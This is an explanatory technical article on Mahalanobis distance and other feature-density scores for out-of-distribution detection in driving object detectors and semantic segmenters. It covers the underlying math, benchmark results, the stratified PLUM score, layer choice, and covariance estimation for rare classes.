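# Mahalanobis distance and feature-density scoring in driving object detectors and segmenters

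## What does a feature-density score measure?

A feature-density score measures how typical a neural network's internal activations on a given input are, compared with its activations on the training data. Engineers use these scores for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means telling whether an input is of a kind the network learned to recognise (in-distribution, or ID). The first such scores were for image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Driving systems need more than one label per image. An object detector draws labelled boxes around the cars and pedestrians in a frame, and a semantic segmenter assigns a class to every pixel. One frame may hold a single unknown object among dozens of familiar ones.

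Detectors and segmenters both choose from a fixed list of classes, so they can give a known label to an object that belongs to none of them. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that gave a moose a known label with high confidence. The detector had been trained on BDD100K, a large set of American driving images with ten classes such as car, pedestrian and traffic sign. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a segmenter that labels the pixels of a tiger "person". The network's last step, a function called the softmax, makes such errors likely. It turns the class scores, or logits, into probabilities that sum to one, so any probability not given to one known class must go to another (or, in a detector, to "background").

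Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims hold only inside the operational design domain, the conditions for which developers specified the system. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night faces a covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the old labels still apply. A feature-density score can rise in either case because it measures how rare the features are and does not directly measure whether the class is new.

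### Where the features come from

The detector in the moose example is Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), which has two stages. First, a stack of convolutional layers turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid with a list of activations at each position. A small network then slides over the grid. At each position it considers nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, corrects their coordinates, and gives each an "objectness" score. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, which gives about 21,600 candidate boxes. The system passes only the best few hundred to the second stage as proposals. The second stage takes the part of the feature map under each proposal, resamples it to a fixed size, and uses it to compute a class and a final box. *Mask R-CNN* (2017) calls the part that processes the whole image the backbone and the part that processes each region the head.

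One can read a feature vector for each box from the detector's head. In *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (2016), the head receives a 7 × 7 grid of features per region and passes it through two layers of 1,024 units before the class and box outputs. The second layer's 1,024 activations describe one proposed object. An object that gets no proposal has no such vector, so a score computed from box features cannot flag it.

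A segmenter assigns a class to every pixel and has no proposals. Its encoder shrinks the image to a low-resolution feature map, which its decoder enlarges to the size of the image. Blum and colleagues take features from an intermediate layer, which yields more than 10,000 vectors per image. Each vector covers a patch of the image, so they score the vectors and then enlarge the map of scores to the size of the image. Averaging each channel of a feature map over all positions gives one vector for the entire image.

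### The Gaussian score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the score from which much of the later work descends. They take a trained classifier and leave its weights alone. Let $f_i$ be the feature vector of training example $i$ in the penultimate layer, and $y_i$ its label. From the $N$ training examples, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, they compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together, the tied covariance:

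$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f_i-\mu_c)(f_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

The model is that features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A new feature vector $f$ then receives the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$D^2(f) = \min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c).$$

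A large value suggests an OOD input. Half the value, plus a constant, is the negative log density of $f$ under the nearest Gaussian. Lee and colleagues use the negative of this value, so a higher score means a more familiar input.

Why Gaussians? Lee and colleagues argue from the form of the softmax. Suppose the features do follow these Gaussians, and class $c$ has prior probability $\beta_c$. By Bayes' rule the probability of class $c$ is proportional to $\beta_c \exp(-\tfrac12 (f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c))$. Multiply out the square. The term $-\tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ is the same for every class, because the covariance is the same, and so it cancels between numerator and denominator. This leaves

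$$P(c\mid f)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top f+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{k}^\top f+b_{k})},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\beta_c ,$$

which is exactly a softmax classifier with weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$.

A softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian features, however. If the density of class $c$ is proportional to $h(f)\exp(w_c^\top f)$, where $h$ is any positive function for which the densities can be normalised, then $h$ cancels just as the quadratic term did, and the result is a softmax of the same form. A good classifier therefore leaves $h$ undetermined, even though the density of a feature vector depends on it. Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as the softmax on three small-image datasets.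 This confirms the boundaries between classes but only weakly tests the density far from all the classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a formal normality test on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian at the 5% level. With enough data, such a test rejects even distributions that are nearly Gaussian, so the result alone does not show how badly the score suffers.

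An example shows what the inverse covariance does. Suppose a class in two dimensions has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no correlation. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{3^2/9}=1$ and $\sqrt{3^2/1}=3$, because the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is three. The Gaussian density at the first point is $e^4$, or about 55, times the density at the second.

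If two equally common classes share this covariance and have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the softmax probability of the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-2x_1/3})$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate. The second coordinate has no effect. The probability is 0.88 both at the class mean (3, 0) and at (3, 30), thirty standard deviations away, but the squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 0 to 900. A real detector with ten classes and a background class has eleven logits, each a linear function of 1,024 features, so the feature vector can move in at least 1,013 independent directions without changing any of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether unknown objects move it in those directions, and whether rain and darkness do too.

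High dimension also changes what counts as far. For a $d$-dimensional Gaussian, the squared distance to the mean averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. With 1,024 features, an ordinary ID object has a squared distance of around 1,024, give or take 45, so the rule of thumb that three standard deviations is a lot becomes useless. Engineers have to set the threshold from ID data instead. An average of $d$ on the training data doesn't support the Gaussian assumption, because the squared distance to an example's own class mean averages the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$ there, which is $d$ whatever the shape of the distribution. With 1,024 features, $\Sigma$ has 524,800 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate when some classes are rare.

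The bare Mahalanobis distance accounts for only part of the success that Lee and colleagues reported. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used images of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD inputs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images, the bare distance rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the highest softmax probability and 86.6% for ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN only with at least one of two additions. Slightly perturbing each input to lower its distance raised the rejection rate to 92.3%, and using a weighted sum of scores from several layers instead raised it to 91.5%. Using both raised it to 96.4%.

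Lee and colleagues tuned the additions on validation images that included 1,000 from the OOD dataset being tested. When they tuned on artificially perturbed ID images instead, the share of house numbers that one network trained on CIFAR-100 rejected dropped from 91.9% to 41.9%. The first addition, the perturbation, may also be unavailable in detectors. Du and colleagues switched it off when they applied the score to Faster R-CNN, because cropping regions interrupts the gradient it requires. The score used in driving perception is therefore weaker than the one that produced the headline results.

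### Other models of density

A Gaussian mixture models the feature density as a weighted sum of Gaussians, $p(f)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(f;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$, whose components need not correspond to classes. For example, trucks seen from the front and from the side can have separate components. The mixture can also be fitted without labels.

Nearest-neighbour scores also drop the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues store the training features, scale each to length one, and score a new vector by its Euclidean distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th nearest stored vector, with $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. Having $k$ of $n$ points within radius $r_k$ gives a local density estimate proportional to $k/(n\,r_k^{\,d})$, so a large radius means a sparse region. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold again accepting 95% of ID images, their score accepted 29.2% of OOD images on average and the Mahalanobis score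 accepted 37.9%. The Mahalanobis score accepted fewer OOD images on three of the five test sets (9% against 28% on house numbers) but far more on the other two, both scene photographs (84% against 48% on the worse one). For segmentation, *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies the same idea at every position of the feature map, averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest stored vectors. Storing and searching the training vectors takes more memory and time than evaluating a fitted formula.

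A normalizing flow learns the shape of the density from the features. It is an invertible network $g$ that maps a feature vector $z$ to a vector $\eta=g(z)$ of the same length, and training adjusts $g$ until the mapped training features look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of $z$ then follows from the change-of-variables formula, which Blum and colleagues use in their segmentation score:

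$$\log p(z)=\log p(\eta)+\log\left|\det\frac{dg}{dz}\right| .$$

The second term corrects for how $g$ stretches and squeezes space. For example, in one dimension, let $g(z)=\ln z$ for positive $z$, with derivative $1/z$. The points $z=0.37$ and $z=2.72$ map to −1 and +1, which are equally likely under the standard Gaussian. But the derivative is 2.72 at the first point and 0.37 at the second, so their densities under the flow are 0.66 and 0.09. Without the correction, the two points would be scored as equally typical. If $g$ is linear plus a shift, the formula reduces to a single Gaussian, and the negative log density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant.

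### Scores computed from the outputs

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separates scores based on features, such as those above, from scores based on the outputs of the model. The simplest output-based score is softmax confidence, the highest class probability. Its main rival is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With logits $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$ it is

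$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k},$$

and a higher energy suggests an OOD input. If all logits fall by the same amount, the softmax probabilities stay as they were, whereas the energy rises by that amount. Liu and colleagues give a pair of images for which this matters. A CIFAR-10 image had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, which is hardly a difference, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets the energy score cut the average share of OOD images that passed as ID from 51% to 33%.

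Liu and colleagues describe the energy as aligned with the density of the inputs, but ordinary classifier training does not guarantee this. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the energies arbitrarily without changing the training loss. The energy is also still a function of the logits, so it is the same at (3, 0) and (3, 30) in the example above. Its practical advantage is that it requires no fitted model and almost no computation beyond the forward pass.

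### Metrics and recurring tests

Using a score to raise alarms requires a threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates the score without choosing one. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD item gets a higher novelty score than a random ID item, and chance is 50%. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% true positives, but the literature defines "positive" in two opposite ways. Object studies such as *VOS* count ID as positive, so an FPR95 of 30% means that 30% of unknown objects pass as known when 95% of known objects are accepted. Road-anomaly studies count the anomaly as positive, so the same value means that 30% of ordinary pixels raise a false alarm when 95% of anomalous pixels are caught.

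Blum and colleagues rank methods by average precision (AP) because anomalous pixels are rare. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and AP averages it over all levels of recall, the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. Suppose 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, and a score flags 95% of them and 5% of the rest. Its FPR95 is 5%, but only about one flagged pixel in eighteen is anomalous. A random score has an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which makes AP values from different datasets hard to compare. AP is also the name of a metric for whole objects, which *OoDIS* (2024) uses for anomalous boxes and masks. This metric counts a predicted object as correct if it overlaps a true one sufficiently.

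For object detectors, most studies reuse the benchmark of Du and colleagues. The detector is trained on either PASCAL-VOC, which has everyday photographs in 20 classes, or BDD100K driving footage. The OOD images come from two general photo collections, MS-COCO (930 images for the VOC detector and 1,880 for the BDD100K one) and OpenImages (1,761 for each). The researchers checked by hand that these images contain no ID class. The benchmark scores only objects that the detector has boxed. The OOD photographs also differ from driving footage in much besides the objects they show.

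The pixel benchmarks build on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from European cities with 19 evaluation classes. For the Static part of Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues made 1,000 test images by pasting animals, furniture and other foreign objects into scenes from the Cityscapes validation set. The Lost & Found part has 275 real test images of small objects on the road. A third part draws new objects from the web at intervals, to catch methods that fit the known ones too closely. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real images and keeps the test labels private. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web, with objects such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with objects on the road ahead, and ignores everything off the road.

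Anomalies make up about 14% of the evaluated pixels in the anomaly track and 0.3% in the obstacle track. The Mahalanobis score's AP was 20.0% on the anomaly track, barely above chance, and 20.9% on the obstacle track, about 70 times chance. The flow-based score of Blum and colleagues reached 37.5% on the anomaly track but only 0.8% on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues attribute the weak results of both scores to the shift away from Cityscapes, particularly the variety of road surfaces in the obstacle images, since unfamiliar asphalt also has unusual features.

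## How is each detected object scored?

A feature-density score needs one feature vector for each object the detector reports. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes how to adapt these scores from image classifiers to detectors. The detector typically makes about 1,000 predictions per image and drops those with confidence below a threshold $t^*$. Faster R-CNN and many other designs then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident box in each group of heavily overlapping ones. The remaining boxes are the detections, and the engineer extracts the feature vector for each one.

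To fit the statistics, the engineer runs the trained detector over the ID training images and collects the feature vectors of its detections. The engineer then groups these vectors by predicted class and computes the class means and tied covariance with the same formulas as for a classifier. The score of a new detection is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A second threshold, $\tau$, separates ID from OOD detections, and Montoya and colleagues set it so that 95% of detected ID objects are classified as ID.

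Developers usually choose $t^*$ to maximise the detector's accuracy on known objects, then use $\tau$ to decide which of the remaining detections to distrust. An object whose boxes all fall below $t^*$ gets no score, however unusual its features. Lowering $t^*$ would allow more unknown objects to be scored, but also more dubious boxes.

The class labels used for fitting are the detector's own predictions, so a van that it mistakes for a truck shifts the truck mean slightly. In Faster R-CNN, the feature vector also describes a slightly different region from the reported box, because the head pools features from the proposal before correcting the coordinates.

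### Detectors with and without object features

Faster R-CNN has a feature vector for each proposal. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, starts from a fixed set of queries and turns each one into a predicted object, so it also has a feature vector for each detection.

YOLOv8, a fast one-stage detector, has no proposals. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (2025) explains that the network has three heads, one per object scale. Each head outputs a grid of vectors, each holding the class scores and box offsets for one predicted box. Montoya and colleagues could not tie any features to a single YOLOv8 detection, because the network ends in convolutions rather than a fully connected layer. It may still be possible to use the activations at the grid position that produced the box as its features.

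They chose another route, a score called LaRD. It crops the last backbone layer under each predicted box, resamples the crop to a 9 × 9 grid, averages each channel, and applies a density score to the result. With YOLOv8 trained on PASCAL-VOC, LaRD's AUROC was between 71% and 82% on four test sets. It trailed softmax confidence on three of them, by about 1, 7 and 14 points. With BDD100K it reached 98.2% and 99.6%, compared with 69.4% for softmax confidence. (The results table lists the BDD100K figures under "Mahalanobis", apparently by mistake, since the paper rules out that score for YOLOv8.)

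*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) computes distances on whole YOLOv8 feature maps, one for each scale, rather than on individual objects. One of its scores is the distance to the fifth-nearest training map. These distances can flag an unusual image but cannot identify which object is unusual.

### Early versions on the logits

Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, scored patches cut around individual objects from two driving datasets, KITTI (four classes) and nuScenes (ten classes), without using a detector. They fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance to the logits of each class and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the Gaussian of the predicted class. If the logits were exactly Gaussian, the squared distance would follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per logit. With four logits, 5% of ID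 objects would then have a squared distance above 9.5. Their alternative score was the cosine of the angle between the logit vector and the class mean, which ignores the covariance and the length of the logit vector.

The OOD images came from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and the classifier's training data included artificial outliers from a generative network. With ID objects as positives, the area under the precision–recall curve on KITTI was 89.9% for the cosine, 79.0% for softmax confidence and 76.4% for the chi-square score. The order was the same on nuScenes. With OOD images as positives, softmax confidence scored highest on both datasets, and the chi-square score did much worse (60.7% against 94.7% on KITTI). Nitsch and colleagues suspect that a better covariance estimate would improve the chi-square score. They also note that some of the ImageNet photographs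 may show cars and other known classes, which they couldn't filter out because the test set has no public labels.

A year later, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, applied logit densities to complete detectors. Their method, GMM-Det, first changes the training so that the logits form tighter clusters. Each class $y$ gets a fixed centre $c_y$, with the value $\alpha$ in its own position and $-\alpha$ in all others. For an object of class $y$ with logit vector $\ell$, the training loss is

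$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(\ell,y)+\lambda\,\lVert \ell-c_y\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and the second term is the anchor loss. Take three classes and $\alpha=5$, so that the first centre is (5, −5, −5). The logits (20, −5, −5) have an even lower classification loss than the centre, but the anchor loss penalises them because they lie 15 units away from it.

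After training, Miller and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to the logits of each class. They use only training detections that give the right class a confidence of at least 0.7 and whose box has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.6 with the labelled object. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They choose the number of mixture components that best separates correct detections from misclassified known objects on validation data, which requires no unknown objects. A new detection's score is its highest log density under any class.

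The tests of GMM-Det hid some classes from the detector during training. For PASCAL-VOC, 15 classes were kept as known, and every training image that contained one of the other five was removed. With Faster R-CNN, GMM-Det reached an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 87.4% for the entropy of the class probabilities. At a threshold that let through 5% of the unknown objects, GMM-Det kept 70.2% of the correct detections, compared with 48.7% for entropy and 55.0% for an ensemble of five detectors. It took 39 milliseconds per frame, compared with 36 for the unmodified detector and 208 for the ensemble. None of the three test datasets shows driving.

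When Miller and colleagues replaced each mixture with a single spherical Gaussian, performance fell significantly. They conclude that one such Gaussian cannot describe a class whose objects vary in type, viewpoint and scale. But a spherical Gaussian has the same variance in every direction, so this comparison changes the shape of the components as well as their number. It does not show whether one Gaussian with a full covariance, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, would have matched the mixture. The anchor loss mainly kept the mixtures simple. Without it, some did slightly better but needed 11 to 14 components instead of five or six.

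Logits are convenient to model because there are few of them, but a density over logits cannot detect feature changes that the last layer ignores, such as the thirty-standard-deviation shift in the earlier two-class example.

### A failure on PASCAL-VOC

Modelling the full feature vector should avoid that limitation, but results on the standard benchmark varied widely with the ID dataset. Du and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the classification branch of Faster R-CNN. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data, AUROC was 59.3% against MS-COCO and 57.4% against OpenImages, not far above chance. With BDD100K as ID data, it was 84.9% and 86.9% respectively.

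The energy score fell from about 83% on PASCAL-VOC to between 77% and 80% on BDD100K, while the Mahalanobis distance improved. This suggests that the BDD100K test is not just easier, even though everyday photographs look less like driving footage than like other everyday photographs. Known objects hidden among the OOD images do not explain the gap either. After Montoya and colleagues removed such images, the Mahalanobis distance on Faster R-CNN still reached only 60–65% on PASCAL-VOC, compared with about 89% on BDD100K.

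The same distance did well on RT-DETR even with PASCAL-VOC as ID data, at 87–97%. But this comparison is confounded because Montoya and colleagues started from an RT-DETR already trained on MS-COCO, whose labelled classes include the bears, zebras and laptops used as unknown objects in the test.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) attributes the failure to the choice of ID boxes that a detection is compared with and the choice of layer that supplies the features. The paper's score, PLUM, changes both without changing the detector's weights.

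### Comparing a box with similar boxes

The features of known objects vary with box size and with whether the image border cuts off the box. Lee, Park and Kang show how this affects distances with an artificial example. Half of the ID boxes and half of the OOD boxes are small, and the rest are large. The average distance is 10 for small ID boxes and 0 for large ones. For OOD boxes, it is 2 higher at each size, or 12 and 2. The distances in each group are Gaussian with variance 1.

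Within one size, the difference between an OOD and an ID distance has mean 2 and variance 2. The OOD box is therefore farther out with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Pooling the sizes adds two other kinds of pair. A small OOD box almost always lies farther out than a large ID box (12 against 0), and a large OOD box almost never lies farther out than a small ID box (2 against 10). The four kinds of pair are equally common, so the pooled AUROC is

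$$\tfrac14(0.92+0.92+1+0)=0.71 .$$

A single threshold of 11.28 keeps 95% of all ID boxes. It rejects 10% of the small ID boxes and almost none of the large ones. It also rejects 76% of the small OOD boxes but none of the large ones.

PLUM avoids this by sorting boxes into groups called strata. There are four size levels, with limits at 112, 224 and 448 pixels for the square root of the box's area. Each level has separate strata for boxes that touch the image border and boxes that do not, which makes eight in all. Let $S$ be the score of a new box, with higher values for more familiar ones, and let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the scores of ID reference boxes in the same stratum. PLUM's output is the rank

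$$u=\frac{1+\#\{i: r_i\le S\}}{n+1},$$

and the box counts as OOD if $u\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-alarm rate. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. Its $u$ was 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

The ranking guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ in every stratum. The proof requires the new ID score to be exchangeable with the reference scores, which means that reordering the $n+1$ scores does not change their joint distribution. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. PLUM flags it only if it is among the $\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$ lowest, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score, so even a useless score would satisfy the bound. The bound limits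 false alarms but does not guarantee that PLUM will catch unknown objects.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. PLUM takes its reference boxes from the detector's training images, where features may differ from those on new images, and boxes in the same image are not independent. Fog that makes known cars look unlike the reference cars would also break the assumption, and the false-alarm rate could then far exceed $\alpha$.

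Lee, Park and Kang therefore measured false alarms on validation images that the detector had not seen. In the table below, all scores use the same backbone features and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The false-alarm columns give the lowest and highest rates across strata, and AUROC is the average over the two OOD collections.

| ID boxes used for comparison | PASCAL-VOC: AUROC | PASCAL-VOC: false alarms | BDD100K: AUROC | BDD100K: false alarms |
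|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.2% | 0.05–20.1% | 94.4% | 0.0–36.6% |
| Same size level | 91.8% | 2.5–6.3% | 96.2% | 3.4–36.2% |
| Same size level and border contact | 91.8% | 0.8–7.4% | 95.9% | 2.6–5.3% |
| As above, with the remaining size trend removed (PLUM) | 93.0% | 0.8–7.5% | 96.3% | 2.6–5.8% |

Size accounts for nearly all of the AUROC gain on PASCAL-VOC. Border contact matters for false alarms in driving footage, because every car that enters or leaves the camera's view passes through a border stratum. If the scoring ignored border contact, more than a third of the known objects in one stratum would raise an alarm.

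The make-up of the two datasets helps explain why pooling hurts PASCAL-VOC much more than BDD100K. On BDD100K, 87% of the ID detections are small boxes away from the border, so comparing a box with all ID boxes mostly means comparing it with that stratum. On PASCAL-VOC, the largest stratum holds only 21% of the detections.

Each stratum also needs enough reference boxes. On BDD100K, the two strata with the largest boxes have 68 and 97 reference boxes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, $\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$ is zero for both, so PLUM could never flag an object there, even one that fills much of the frame. Using more reference images would solve this, and more are available because Lee, Park and Kang used only 10,000 of the roughly 70,000 BDD100K training images.

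Ranking within strata can also lower AUROC. On Deformable DETR, another transformer-based detector, it lowered the BDD100K average from 95.8% to 94.4%. Only 2.7% of the ID detections touched the image border, compared with about a third of the OOD detections. Both known and unknown objects at the border had large distances, so border contact itself raised the pooled AUROC. That advantage comes from how people frame the photographs in MS-COCO and OpenImages, and a car's camera would not reproduce it.

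### Which layer to read

PLUM takes its features from the last stage of the backbone, called res5 in ResNet-50. It lays a 7 × 7 grid over the proposal, samples the 2,048 channels of the feature map at each cell, and averages the 49 cells. It then scales the resulting vector to length one. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this scaling removes the score's dependence on the length of the feature vector. PLUM estimates the class means and a tied covariance, stabilised by shrinkage, from half of the training images. It uses the other half to compute the reference scores and to fit a line in each stratum that removes the remaining size trend.

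Res5 is a compromise between very early layers, which describe local patterns such as edges more than objects, and layers built only for the known classes. It is the last layer before what Lee, Park and Kang call the detector's task boundary, where those class-specific layers begin. In Faster R-CNN, these are the feature pyramid, which combines backbone maps of different resolutions, and the head. Training does not push these layers to keep what distinguishes a giraffe from a horse if "giraffe" is not a class.

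They tested this by applying the same distance at each layer of Faster R-CNN, first against all ID boxes and then within strata. The table gives AUROC averaged over the two OOD collections.

| Layer | PASCAL-VOC: all boxes | PASCAL-VOC: within strata | BDD100K: all boxes | BDD100K: within strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res2 (early backbone) | 72.5% | 86.8% | 53.5% | 89.6% |
| res3 | 66.9% | 88.4% | 51.8% | 92.3% |
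| res4 | 63.5% | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| res5 (last backbone stage) | 74.2% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9% | 82.3% | – | – |
| First head layer | 54.7% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 88.2% |
| Second head layer | 58.5% | 65.0% | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| Logits | 78.0% | 76.9% | 86.8% | 84.1% |

Within strata, AUROC rises along the backbone and falls after it on both datasets. Starting from the second head layer on PASCAL-VOC, moving to res5 adds 15.7 points and ranking within strata adds 6.5, but doing both adds 34.5, more than the sum of the separate gains. The drop after the backbone is larger in Deformable DETR, from 92.9% at the backbone to 48.8% at the decoder, its last stage, when PASCAL-VOC is the ID dataset.

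Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) had already found in *SAFE* that the choice of layer matters for object detectors. The most useful layers in their tests were residual convolutions followed directly by batch normalisation, both standard parts of a backbone. Du and colleagues found the last head layer slightly better than the one before it when they trained with virtual outliers. Both head layers lie past the task boundary, so this doesn't conflict with the table.

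The figures support scoring objects with backbone features, but they do not show that the head has discarded the evidence. The logits are a linear function of the second head layer's output, so any evidence in the logits must already be in that output. Yet on PASCAL-VOC the logits reach 78.0% and the second head layer only 58.5%. Lee, Park and Kang acknowledge that a distance can dilute evidence confined to a few directions in feature space.

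A rough calculation with Gaussian features shows how strong the dilution can be. Suppose an unknown object differs from known ones by six standard deviations along a single direction, which adds 36 to its squared distance. With 1,024 features, the squared distances of ID objects have a standard deviation of about 45, so an increase of 36 is within ordinary variation. With the 21 logits of the PASCAL-VOC detector, the standard deviation is 6.5, so the same increase stands out clearly. Since res5 has twice as many features as the head layer, a difference there must be larger or spread over more directions to be detectable.

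The gap between the datasets is therefore only partly explained. Within strata, it shrinks to about three points at res5 but remains above 21 points at the second head layer. The head evidently responds differently to the unknown objects in the two tests. One plausible reason is that a detector trained on horses and dogs may map zebras and bears close to classes it knows, whereas nothing in BDD100K's list of road users and traffic signs resembles those animals.

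### Benchmark results and the background test

The next table gives AUROC on Du and colleagues' benchmark. All the figures come from tests that Lee, Park and Kang ran with Faster R-CNN. VOS retrains the detector on virtual outliers. SAFE, by Wilson and colleagues, trains a small extra network on backbone features.

| Score | PASCAL-VOC / MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC / OpenImages | BDD100K / MS-COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages |
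|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 55.4% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Energy score | 83.6% | 82.6% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| VOS | 89.6% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| SAFE | 78.6% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, but Lee, Park and Kang left out methods that consult large external models. With BDD100K as the ID dataset and the threshold set to accept 95% of ID detections, PLUM still accepts 24% of the OOD detections from MS-COCO and 14% of those from OpenImages. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID dataset, it accepts 44% and 29%, and SAFE does better on OpenImages, at 24%. One of PLUM's failures is a zebra that the detector classifies as a horse. Rejecting 5% of ID detections also produces about one false alarm per frame on BDD100K, whose validation images average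 about 21 detections.

PLUM is also less sensitive to box placement than the older score, the Mahalanobis distance on head features. Lee, Park and Kang shifted box edges at random until the new boxes had an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals. PLUM lost at most 0.6 points of AUROC, whereas the older score lost between 8 and 16. Averaging over the grid discards the object's position in the box, while the head's fully connected layers respond to it.

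In this benchmark, every ID box comes from one dataset and every OOD box from another, so a score could do well by responding to the style of the photographs. To check this, Lee, Park and Kang copied each detection's box, without resizing it, to a randomly chosen patch of background that no detection touched. If a score responds only to objects, the AUROC between the background boxes of ID images and those of OOD images should be 50%. PLUM's AUROC was within six points of 50% in three of the four dataset pairings, but it reached 73.5% with PASCAL-VOC as ID and OpenImages as OOD.

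Part of PLUM's 94.5% in that pairing therefore probably reflects the dataset rather than the object. Two other factors may contribute. The test excludes only detections, so some background boxes may contain unknown objects that the detector missed. Features at the last backbone stage also depend on a region larger than the box, so a nearby unknown object can affect the features of a box that contains only grass.

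Other scores were further from 50%. SAFE was off by 21 to 44 points, depending on the pairing. The Mahalanobis distance on head features was off by 14 and 27 points on BDD100K, where it had seemed to work. The published figures for the Mahalanobis distance omit the direction of the departure, so they do not prove that image style inflated its AUROC.

A second check replaced the ID detections from PASCAL-VOC images with detections of the same classes in MS-COCO images, so that known and unknown objects came from one collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, while PLUM's changed by 0.6. This is good evidence that PLUM responds to the objects when the unknowns come from MS-COCO. Lee, Park and Kang did not run an equivalent check for BDD100K, with known and unknown objects in the same driving footage.

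## How are covariances estimated when some classes are rare?

Mahalanobis distance depends on an inverse covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from driving data because some classes are very rare. For the BDD100K training set, *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) lists 443,160 cars but only 4,517 riders and 3,002 motorcycles. The paper omits trains, of which the training set has 179. *Multilevel Knowledge Transfer for Cross-Domain Object Detection* (2021) lists 52,088 training objects in Cityscapes. Cars and people make up 86% of them, and there are only 737 motorcycles, 484 trucks, 380 buses and 168 trains.

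If a detector describes each object with 1,024 features and a class has 200 objects, the 524,800 distinct entries of the class's covariance matrix must be estimated from only 200 deviations from the class mean. These deviations sum to zero, so at most 199 are linearly independent, and the matrix has rank at most 199. The estimated variance is zero in the other 825 directions, so the matrix has no inverse. The four rarest Cityscapes classes would all have this problem.

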